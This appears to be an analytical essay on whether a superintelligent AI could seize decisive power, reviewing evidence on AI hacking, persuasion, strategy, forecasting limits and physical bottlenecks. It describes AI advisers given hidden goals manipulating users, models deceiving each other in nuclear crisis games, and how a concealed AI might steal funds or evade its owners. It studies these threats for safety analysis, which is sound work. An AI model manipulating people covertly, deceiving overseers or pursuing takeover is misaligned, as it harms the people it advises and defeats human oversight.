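In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model's hacking ability worried the company so much that it at first gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes the skill of finding a flaw in software from that of working out how to use a known flaw to break in.

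Mythos Preview was clearly better than its predecessors at exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used an index of about fifteen tests and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence that it was better at finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of computing for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, widely used software that people had already checked with several AI tools.

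Britain's AI Security Institute found, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, that the model was significantly better than earlier ones at simulated attacks that require many steps. It was the first model to take over one of the simulated networks, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months. It revised that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and newer models then exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

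These abilities had less immediate effect than many people expected. In May, a month after the announcement, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) described a measured reaction among security specialists, and Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) stressed how much depended on people who could direct the models and check their findings. Both articles became less reassuring in July, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test.

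To gain lasting power from a break-in, an intruder must also stay hidden or do something that repairs can't undo, such as stealing secrets or money. Once the owners of a system notice an intruder, they can repair the flaw, change the passwords and restore the data from backups. Theft suits an AI that wants to grow, but taking and keeping control of a country's computers would require winning against repair crews for months or years.

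### Persuasion

AI is now better than expert humans at changing people's opinions in written conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a chat with a human or an AI persuader. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though they had helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win a £1,000 prize. After eight hours with a coaching tool that let them see what the AI would have said in their place, the debaters improved by only about one point, which could have been chance.

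The advantage came mainly from speed. AI wrote almost 300 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all groups, persuaders who made more factual claims changed opinions more, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that AI has discovered a deep way to control human minds.

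An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, and giving it personal information about the user added less than one point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added more than two points compared with simply asking it to be persuasive. Special training raised the effect of one small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a version of the far larger GPT-4o. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. If these results hold for newer models, the owner of the most powerful AI would have only a modest lead in persuasion, because rivals could train cheaper models to be nearly as persuasive.

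Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the later study, among people who answered again after a typical delay of ten months, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to almost nothing.

The researchers in these experiments also paid people to have a conversation about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations.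 Other participants had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The hidden campaign failed partly because the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about economics, 40 per cent of the group never saw an argument about basic income. Those who did changed their minds only slightly, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company trying to sway the public through its chatbot would therefore have to choose between subtle persuasion that has little effect and open arguments that are more likely to drive customers away.

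Suspicion weakens open persuasion too, but only if people know what to be suspicious of. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 people in Britain talk to a persuasive chatbot. It moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one saying the content was AI-generated. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its aim, the effect fell to 6.3 points. But in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a shopping chatbot got about 61 per cent of participants to choose a sponsored product, and an explicit warning reduced this only to 55.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its intentions reduced its success more, to 40.7 per cent.

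These results suggest that an AI would struggle to win over a whole population in secret. But a takeover might depend on a few people in important jobs, and they might ask an AI for advice. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 120 people in which an AI adviser was given a hidden goal, such as getting the user to hire the weaker candidate or grant access to private files. Users made the choice that served this goal 65.4 per cent of the time. The participants had little at stake, and a minister would have other advisers. Still, people who ask an AI what to do give it a chance to influence them that the assistant in Velez's study rarely found. This makes Sotala's scenario of a company guided by its AI strategic adviser more plausible than one in which a chatbot persuades the public to surrender.

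### Strategy

Strategic judgement is harder to test, because a realistic test needs a capable opponent and may take years. The clearest numbers come from short military planning exercises. Breaking Defense (2025) describes a US Air Force experiment in which human staff wrote three plans for striking a set of targets in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds. The AI tools were about 400 times as fast per plan, but some of their plans would not have worked.

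A later experiment had better results. According to Nellis Air Force Base, 97 per cent of the best AI tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans that people took about 19 minutes to write. Breaking Defense (2026) adds that the organisers saw no invented facts, which language models sometimes produce. The figures compare the best AI tool with typical staff, and a plan that looks viable to an assessor may still fail against an enemy who is also planning. Even so, a commander who can compare dozens of sound plans in a few minutes has an advantage over one who is still waiting for a first plan.

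Crisis games come closer to what Bostrom means by strategy. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The models tried to predict and deceive each other, sometimes signalling peace while preparing to attack. But threats more often led to escalation than to compliance, and no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when it was losing badly. An AI that began with fewer resources than its opponents would need to know when to give way, so refusing to do so would be a serious weakness in a bid for power.

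The models' skill also depended heavily on the situation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one. Six games are too few to show which model is the better strategist, but the reversal suggests that a model's success in one kind of crisis is a poor guide to its success in another. No humans played, so the games don't show whether AI handles these crises better than people do. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that systematic comparisons with human decisions in realistic simulations are still scarce. Strategy may be the most important ability on these lists, but it has the least evidence of superhuman performance.

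### Earning money

Earning money is unusual among the abilities Bostrom lists because an AI could do it openly and legally, at least on behalf of an owner. In 2025 Anthropic let one of its models run a small shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into giving them discounts. AI has since become much better at long tasks, so that result is a poor guide to what the latest models could earn.

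There is stronger evidence that AI can persuade people to donate money. Hackenburg and Wagner's team also compared AI with professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI conversations nor those with fundraisers had a detectable effect.

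Hacking could be another source of money. Epoch AI's review includes a test based on 405 programs that handle cryptocurrency payments and that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. In simulation, Mythos Preview broke into every one that Anthropic tried. These programs had known weaknesses, and their owners had already lost the money, so the test doesn't show how much an AI could steal today. But it suggests that an AI without a bank account might be able to fund itself.

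Money brings control only as long as other people honour it. In the discussion of Grace's notes, one participant worried that an AI trading shares could make trillions of dollars and spend them on more powerful AI. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets before they let one trader own so much. A third was more concerned about an AI that ran a shipping conglomerate, because it would know how to act in the physical world. The reply about closing markets is persuasive for extreme wealth, but an AI might not need trillions. A few billion dollars would buy a lot of computing without alarming anyone, particularly if the money belonged to a well-known company.

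### When defenders have similar AI

Most of this evidence concerns AI acting on people who have no AI or use it badly. By the time an AI could attempt a takeover, its targets would probably have good AI too. In hacking, they already do. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. In Uren's reading, the agencies think nobody can now restrict powerful hacking AI to well-meaning users.

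A simple calculation shows why defence against hacking is difficult. Suppose a system has *N* serious flaws, the defender finds and repairs each with probability *d*, and the attacker finds each with probability *a*. If the two searches are independent, the chance that the attacker has at least one way in is

1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))<sup>*N*</sup>

An attacker needs only one flaw to break into a system, so the defender has to repair almost all of them. If there are 100 flaws and the attacker finds one in ten, repairing 90 per cent of them still leaves a 63 per cent chance of a break-in. Repairing 99 per cent reduces it to about 10 per cent.

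But searches by similar AIs would not be independent. They would tend to find the same flaws, and the defender can search first, before releasing the software. The attacker would then find little that the defender had missed, much as Mythos Preview found little in curl. Equal AI therefore favours a defender who searches early and repairs quickly. But many hospitals and small companies take months to install repairs, which is why Epoch AI expects successful attacks to rise sharply unless they install them much faster. An attacker with clearly better AI would have an advantage over even the fastest defender, because it could find flaws that the defender's tools could not.

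Similar AI also helps against manipulation. Wachowiak and colleagues gave some users a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and privately warned them when it detected manipulation. The dishonest adviser's success fell from 65.4 to 30.4 per cent, although the warden was a weaker model than the adviser. The warden also made users a little too cautious with honest advisers, whose success fell by 8.6 percentage points. These results suggest that a defender may not need to match the attacker's ability to detect manipulation. But nearly a third of the attempts still worked, and an attacker who could try many officials would need only a few to succeed.

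A warden also has to be independent. If one company supplied both the adviser and the warden, or the AI used by both sides in an election, it could decide what each would say. Hackenburg and Wagner's team warns that power could then go to the suppliers of persuasive AI even if everyone had equal access to it. A company or government may gain more from controlling other people's AI systems than from having the most persuasive one.

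Rivals with equally good AI would limit the gains from both strategy and making money, but in different ways. A better plan helps only until opponents can anticipate it, so two equally good AI strategists should mostly cancel each other out. Two companies with equally productive AI can both produce more, but competition lowers prices and passes much of the gain to customers. A firm can become very rich while it alone has the technology, but its wealth may stop growing once rivals have it too.

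Improving AI and inventing new technology are less vulnerable to an opponent's response than hacking and manipulation are. A security team can repair the flaw a hacker used, and a warden can warn a manipulator's target, but a rival that invents a faster chip keeps it and can use it to design the next one. To end that advantage, the other side has to copy the invention, make its own or stop the rival from using it.

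## How far ahead can any planner see?

Even a superb strategist can lose to events that nobody foresaw. Some systems cannot be forecast beyond a certain time ahead, however intelligent the forecaster is. If politics and war are among them, a superintelligence would have a smaller edge over people in long-range planning than in mathematics or programming.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. An error too small to notice today will be about a thousand times larger in 20 days and a million times larger in 40. The prediction horizon is the time after which the forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, give the usual approximation for how long a forecast stays good enough:

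*T* ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Here δ is the error in the starting data, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and λ is the rate at which errors grow. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day. Starting data a thousand times more accurate would then extend the forecast by about 20 days, and data ten times more accurate would extend it by less than a week.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use this result to argue against the assumption that a superintelligence could do almost anything. They imagine a mind with unlimited computing power and memory that still has to obey the laws of physics. Its instruments would have finite precision, and quantum uncertainty would remain even with the best instruments. Chaos would amplify these errors until the forecast was useless. The essay concludes that chaotic systems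 offer diminishing returns to intelligence. In a contest, this helps the weaker side, because beyond the horizon both sides can know only averages.

The formula still allows a forecaster to see as far ahead as they like, provided the starting data are good enough. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that for some systems even this is impossible. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains why with a simple series. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 kilometres wide in the best global models, and ignore differences within each box. Suppose such a model gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes removes some errors, but leaves errors in smaller swirls of air, which grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds half as much again, and so on:

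7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Infinitely small boxes would therefore only double the original seven days. Valadão and colleagues estimate that in turbulent air, with a wind of 10 metres a second and turbulence on a scale of one kilometre, errors in the smallest swirls grow nearly threefold every few thousandths of a second. By their estimate, keeping those errors small for one extra second would require starting data about 10<sup>137</sup> times more accurate.

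Lorenz's argument for a limit on prediction depends on small swirls carrying enough energy, and *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* found that only some flows have a finite prediction horizon. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the limit follows rigorously from the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI's later proof that a fluid can break down concerns a specially constructed flow, so it does not show that ordinary weather has such a limit.

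### AI and the two-week limit

AI models that learn from about 40 years of weather records now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures, and need far less computing. Few theorists expected this. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that forecasting from data alone would take 10<sup>30</sup> years of records. That estimate assumed a forecaster who looks for a past day resembling today, whereas neural networks learn general patterns of change. An apparent limit on forecasting may therefore apply only to one method.

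The belief that nobody can forecast daily weather more than about two weeks ahead also began as an estimate, from a 1960s model in which errors doubled every five days. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested it with GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind. They made 732 forecasts for dates in 2020, compared each with the weather that followed, and repeatedly adjusted the starting data to reduce the error. This cut the ten-day error by 86 per cent. In a smaller set, adjusted to fit 32 days of weather, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and showed some skill for 33. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in weather data, so the adjusted data were not wildly unrealistic.

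However, Vonich and Hakim could find these starting points only because they already knew how the weather had turned out. When they fitted forecasts to just the first 14 days, errors began growing at an ordinary pace after day 14, much as if the model had received fresh data that day. Four days ahead, the improved starting points cut GraphCast's error by 62 per cent but cut the error of a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21 per cent, so some of the adjustments were probably compensating for GraphCast's own faults. The study makes the two-week limit look less certain, but nobody can yet use its method to forecast next month's weather.

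AI weather models usually lack the rapid growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. Of the four versions of Pangu-Weather they compared, the one that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. Errors grew much faster in the one-hour version, at a rate closer to that of a physics-based model, and its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. An AI model's slow error growth is therefore weak evidence about the real atmosphere. The comparison also suggests that a planner interested in broad outcomes may forecast them better by ignoring detail.

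### Systems without shortcuts

Some systems may be hard to forecast even when their rules and starting state are known exactly. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to run it step by step. His favourite examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules for determining the next colour, and some produce patterns that look random. Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) that AI would face the same barrier, since jumping ahead to the answer would require it to be "infinitely smarter" than the system.

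Wolfram's claim that most complex systems are irreducible is a conjecture, as *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) points out. Mathematicians have proved the narrower results that some problems need more computing steps than others, however clever the program, and that no general shortcut can greatly speed up a universal machine (one that can run any program).

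Even for very simple systems, the proof that no shortcut can predict their behaviour is incomplete. Rule 110, one of the 256 elementary cellular automata, is universal, and Neary and Woods proved that predicting it is "P-complete", which puts it among the hardest problems that computers can solve in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists think such problems can't be solved much faster by dividing the work among many processors, but nobody has proved it. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) adds that under a stricter definition, Rule 110's irreducibility still needs a proof. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered prize money for settling whether the central column of Rule 30 ever starts repeating, which it doesn't in the first billion steps. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) rules out a column that settles on one colour forever, but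 leaves open whether it could settle into a longer repeating pattern.

Irreducibility is a weak limit on planners when the system they want to predict is slow, because a fast computer can still simulate it faster than it unfolds, as weather forecasters do every day. The limit matters more when the system contains computers as powerful as the planner's own. An AI could not, in general, simulate an equally large and fast rival quickly enough to learn its decisions before the rival made them. A world with several comparable AI systems would therefore be harder for any of them to predict than a world with only one.

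A planner may also need only a rough answer. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2003), Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells of automata into blocks and found simpler rules describing the blocks for 240 of the 256 automata, including Rule 110. Some of these simplifications provide very little information, though. One for Rule 110 shows only that a certain five-cell pattern never appears after the start. Physics has more useful examples. *Prediction* (2010) notes that the path of each air molecule in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Anyone with a thermometer can still forecast the room's temperature an hour from now.

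### Societies, markets and wars

It is unclear whether human affairs are chaotic in the strict sense, because nobody has listed all the variables that describe a society or measured λ for one. Small accidents can have large effects. In 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn and stopped near one of the archduke's would-be killers, and the assassination led to a world war. But historians disagree about whether a similar war would have started anyway. Many totals, such as next year's births, are also easy to forecast.

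Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably, and a society that goes to war may be like this. They also note that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and think it likely that some important human behaviour is inherently unpredictable. This would make people harder to manipulate, since a manipulator could not foresee every response, but it would protect them only from precise control. The AI adviser in Wachowiak's experiment usually achieved its goal without needing to know exactly what anyone would say.

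Records of human forecasts give a rough idea of how far ahead people can predict. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades, and found that their accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away. In a later tournament funded by American intelligence agencies, the best amateurs, whom he called superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than ordinary participants were about events 100 days away. Ordinary forecasters were therefore not at a natural limit. In October 2025 the best language model on ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of human and AI forecasters, still trailed the superforecasters, although the gap was closing. Beating them would show that AI can predict the coming months better than people can, but it would be little evidence that AI can predict the next decade.

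Unlike the weather, people also react to forecasts. If traders learn that a share will rise tomorrow, they buy it today and the price rises at once. Much of the unpredictability of markets therefore comes from competition between forecasters and need not involve chaos. A trader with a better method could profit from it until others found it too. In war, opponents also hide their plans and may choose among them at random, which limits prediction as it does in games.

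### Steering without foresight

Gaining power depends less on knowing the future than on being able to change it. A driver who can't predict the traffic an hour ahead can still reach the airport by watching the road and steering. Suppose a planner can measure the earlier system, whose errors double every two days, and correct its course once a day. Between corrections the error grows by a factor of only about 1.4. If each correction is accurate, the planner can keep the system near the desired path for years, although a forecast would fail within weeks. Sensitivity to small changes can even reduce the effort needed to steer. In 1990 the physicists Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed that tiny, well-timed adjustments could hold a chaotic system on a regular path.

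If a plan has 20 steps and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has only a 12 per cent chance. If the planner notices each failure and can retry that step once at the same odds, the chance rises to 82 per cent. But correcting a failure takes information, time and the means to act. A government has officials and sensors in many places and can usually recover from a failed attempt. An AI hiding from its owners might have few chances to observe the results of its actions, and each correction could reveal it.

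Planners can also choose actions that help in many possible futures. A LessWrong commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argued that an AI asked to solve a problem would make plans that "do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". Money, computers and allies are useful whoever wins the next election. Disaster relief agencies already plan in a similar way. Palmer describes how they use about 50 slightly different weather forecasts to estimate the chance of an extreme event and, if the chance passes a threshold, send food and medicine before they know whether the event will happen.

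A planner can also make its surroundings more predictable. Governments do this with laws, censuses and standard procedures, and factories do it by keeping out dust and controlling the temperature. A company whose AI ran most offices in a country might be able to forecast those offices' decisions because it had designed the software that made them. But this works best for a planner that already has a lot of control, so it better explains how an advantage might grow than how a newcomer would get one.

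A planner might also gain by causing disorder that shortens everyone's planning horizon but hurts others more. The AI tools in the US Air Force's first experiment planned in seconds, while people took many minutes. If conditions changed every five minutes, human plans would be out of date before they were finished, but the AI could keep making new ones if it received good information and its forces could respond. However, the disorder could spread to the power stations, chip factories and supply routes that the planner also depends on.

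Chaos rules out some of the feats that stories attribute to superintelligence. A planner could not send one carefully worded email today and rely on it to bring down a particular government in ten years if the result depended on thousands of unstable events in between. It also could not be sure how a long war would unfold. But chaos does not prevent a planner from building resources, reacting faster than its rivals or striking within a short period that it can forecast well. Heninger and Johnson's argument is therefore much stronger against a hidden AI that must get a long plan right at the first attempt than against a state or a widely used group of AI systems that can keep adjusting.

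## How much would the physical world slow a fast thinker?

A planner that adjusts its plans as events unfold has to wait for those events. Cells take days to grow and chip factories take years to build, however fast anyone thinks. If such delays are long enough, even a superintelligence would gain power slowly, and its rivals would have time to respond.

By Amdahl's law, faster thinking shortens only the part of a project spent thinking. Suppose a project takes five years, with four spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments and construction. However fast the team thought, the project would still take at least a year. Thinking ten times faster would cut the total to 1.4 years, and thinking a thousand times faster would cut it to a year and about a day and a half.

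The table gives typical durations for some common delays. The biological figures come from *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's 2024 essay on what AI might do for humanity. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study of economic leads in AI, gives the ranges for data centres and chip plants. The figure for ordinary factories comes from *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought.

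| Step | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| Growing bacteria or other cells | Days, sometimes weeks |
| Animal experiments | Months or more |
| Human experiments | Often years, or decades for long-term effects |
| Building an ordinary factory | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a data centre | 1.25 to 5.5 years |
| Building a chip plant | 2.5 to 6.5 years |

Some of this time depends on people's choices as well as on physics. Slow permits and shortages of parts can add years to a construction project. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. A government in a hurry can waive its own rules and pay builders to work day and night. An AI acting in secret could do neither, and it would have trouble hiding a construction site.

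### Returns to intelligence

Amodei proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence helps with a task when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five things that could similarly limit a laboratory full of brilliant minds: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, constraints from people (such as laws and habits), and the laws of physics.

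He still expects science to advance quickly. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and guesses that it would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years.

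Amodei's main argument is that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that more talent would bring many more of them. The same few researchers often make several such discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of these discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. This example is weaker than it looks, because we know only in hindsight that CRISPR was the bacterial curiosity to pursue. A researcher in 1990 would have had many other curiosities to investigate, and only experiments could have shown which were useful.

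Amodei doubts that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. These views are consistent because he expects a fixed delay rather than a fixed rate of progress. A series of experiments that each depend on the last takes a minimum time, but a large enough workforce could run thousands of these series in parallel. A superintelligence might therefore produce little new technology in its first year and a great deal in its fifth, so opponents who wanted to stop it would do best to act early.

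The AI researcher François Chollet, in comments discussed on the blog Noahpinion, suspects that returns to intelligence diminish for another reason. He regards intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper limit, roughly how much a mind can get out of the information it has. Improving it is therefore like making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. He still expects machines to benefit from faster processing and perfect memory. If he is right, machines would gain more from speed than from better judgement, but physical delays limit how much speed helps.

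### Can better thinking replace experiments?

A better thinker might need fewer experiments, which would shorten the waiting time that Amdahl's law treats as fixed. Suppose the year of waiting in the five-year project consists of 12 one-month experiments, each depending on the one before. A mind that learned twice as much from every experiment might need only six, and could finish the project in little more than six months.

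*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran the experiments. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single chip and could run only one experiment at a time. The baseline was the best attempt at each problem by any of 24 human experts. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental time 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). If the same ratio applied to the five-year project, the year of waiting would shrink to about five months. The leading models' efficiency had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

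These problems suited machines, because an attempt usually took less than ten minutes to score. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, as often happens in real research. The efficiency of two models fell by about half, although the test was too small to rule out chance. The models' final results, ignoring how long they took, also improved much more slowly, doubling in quality about every 15 months. Neither the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified nor the human experts' submissions contained a fundamentally new component, so the test provides little evidence about whether models or experts would be better at inventing something new.

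Extra thought can replace some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think at length between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient, though this too could be chance. In another test, models predicted the results of experiments. The best models were about halfway in accuracy between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, which would still be imperfect because repeating an experiment gives slightly different results. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. But these experiments ran on computers, and predicting how a new drug will affect a human body is much harder.

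A thinker can also save time by running many experiments at once. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory tests of proteins designed by a general-purpose model. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins to attach to five target proteins, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9 per cent) attached to their targets, with at least one success for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a success rate of 19 per cent, though in a separate experiment.

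A laboratory can test many designs together, so a success rate of one in nine uses more materials but adds very little time. If each design independently had a 10.9 per cent chance of working, testing 20 would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. GPT-6 did better at the easier task of rewriting the target-binding parts of existing nanobodies (small antibody fragments), where 128 of 182 new versions worked.

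However, attaching to a target is only an early step towards a useful medicine. Testing a hundred candidates in animals at once doesn't make the animals respond any sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that more hardware allows more experiments in each round, but additional rounds of learning from the results require more time.

Somebody also has to do the laboratory work. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributes AI's slower progress in biology than in mathematics to biology's dependence on real experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices, found that help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of laboratory tasks. The models tested are now well over a year old, and newer ones may help novices more, but the result fits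 Levy's suggestion that some practical knowledge is hard to put into words. An AI that could hire an experienced laboratory would have a large advantage over one that had to rely on untrained supporters.

### Slow adoption

New technology also takes time to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor make this central to their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which argues for treating AI as a normal technology. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, developing products that use it, and the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly affected productivity statistics. Factories benefited fully only after owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

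Testing in the real world can be slow too. Self-driving cars improved through repeated practice, as game-playing programs do, but they took more than two decades rather than a few hours. Developers could not safely put large numbers of unreliable cars on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same problem wherever AI has to learn by experimenting on people, as in drug testing or economic policy, because societies will not let such experiments grow quickly.

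This is good evidence that AI will take a long time to transform whole economies, but it is less relevant to a decisive strategic advantage. One state or company can adopt a technology early, and its lead grows if others adopt it slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, and the safety concerns that slowed self-driving cars might not restrain a government at war or an AI indifferent to casualties. The history of electricity is more relevant, because an army that bought superhuman AI might also have to reorganise before it gained much.

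Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, replies that AI able to do any human job would spread more like an influx of skilled workers than a new kind of machine. That seems right for office work, since an employer could give the AI the same instructions as a new employee, but for physical work the AI would need a body.

### Robots that build robots

If a country built twice as many factories today, many would stand empty for lack of workers. Robots that could do all physical work would remove this limit, because factories could make the robots and the robots could build more factories. Davidson and Hadshar call the resulting growth an industrial explosion. They expect it to begin later than an intelligence explosion and to run more slowly, since copying a program is much easier than copying a factory.

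In their first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through a phone camera and giving advice. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run firms, and two from office workers moving into manual jobs. Multiplying these factors probably exaggerates the gain, because good workers are part of what makes well-run firms productive. But this stage needs few new machines, so it could start quickly.

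In the next stage, robots replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how quickly the robots could double in number:

- American manufacturers produce about $2.6 trillion of value a year using $5.4 trillion worth of buildings and equipment. If all of that output were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might reduce this to one.
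- A humanoid robot that worked day and night as well as a very good worker could do about $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Allowing for the cost of building new robot factories raises this to between one and two years, and savings on human labour bring it back to about one.

Davidson and Hadshar give the initial doubling time as about a year in some passages and "a few years" in others. By comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's stock of industrial robots took six years.

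They expect growth to accelerate because products usually become cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Based on other industries, they think the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. The total time depends heavily on these guesses. If the first doubling takes one year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, there would be 512 times as many robots after nine doublings, which take 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25 years. The next doubling would take less than seven weeks. If the first doubling takes two years and the growth rate doubles after every five, the same nine doublings take 14 years.

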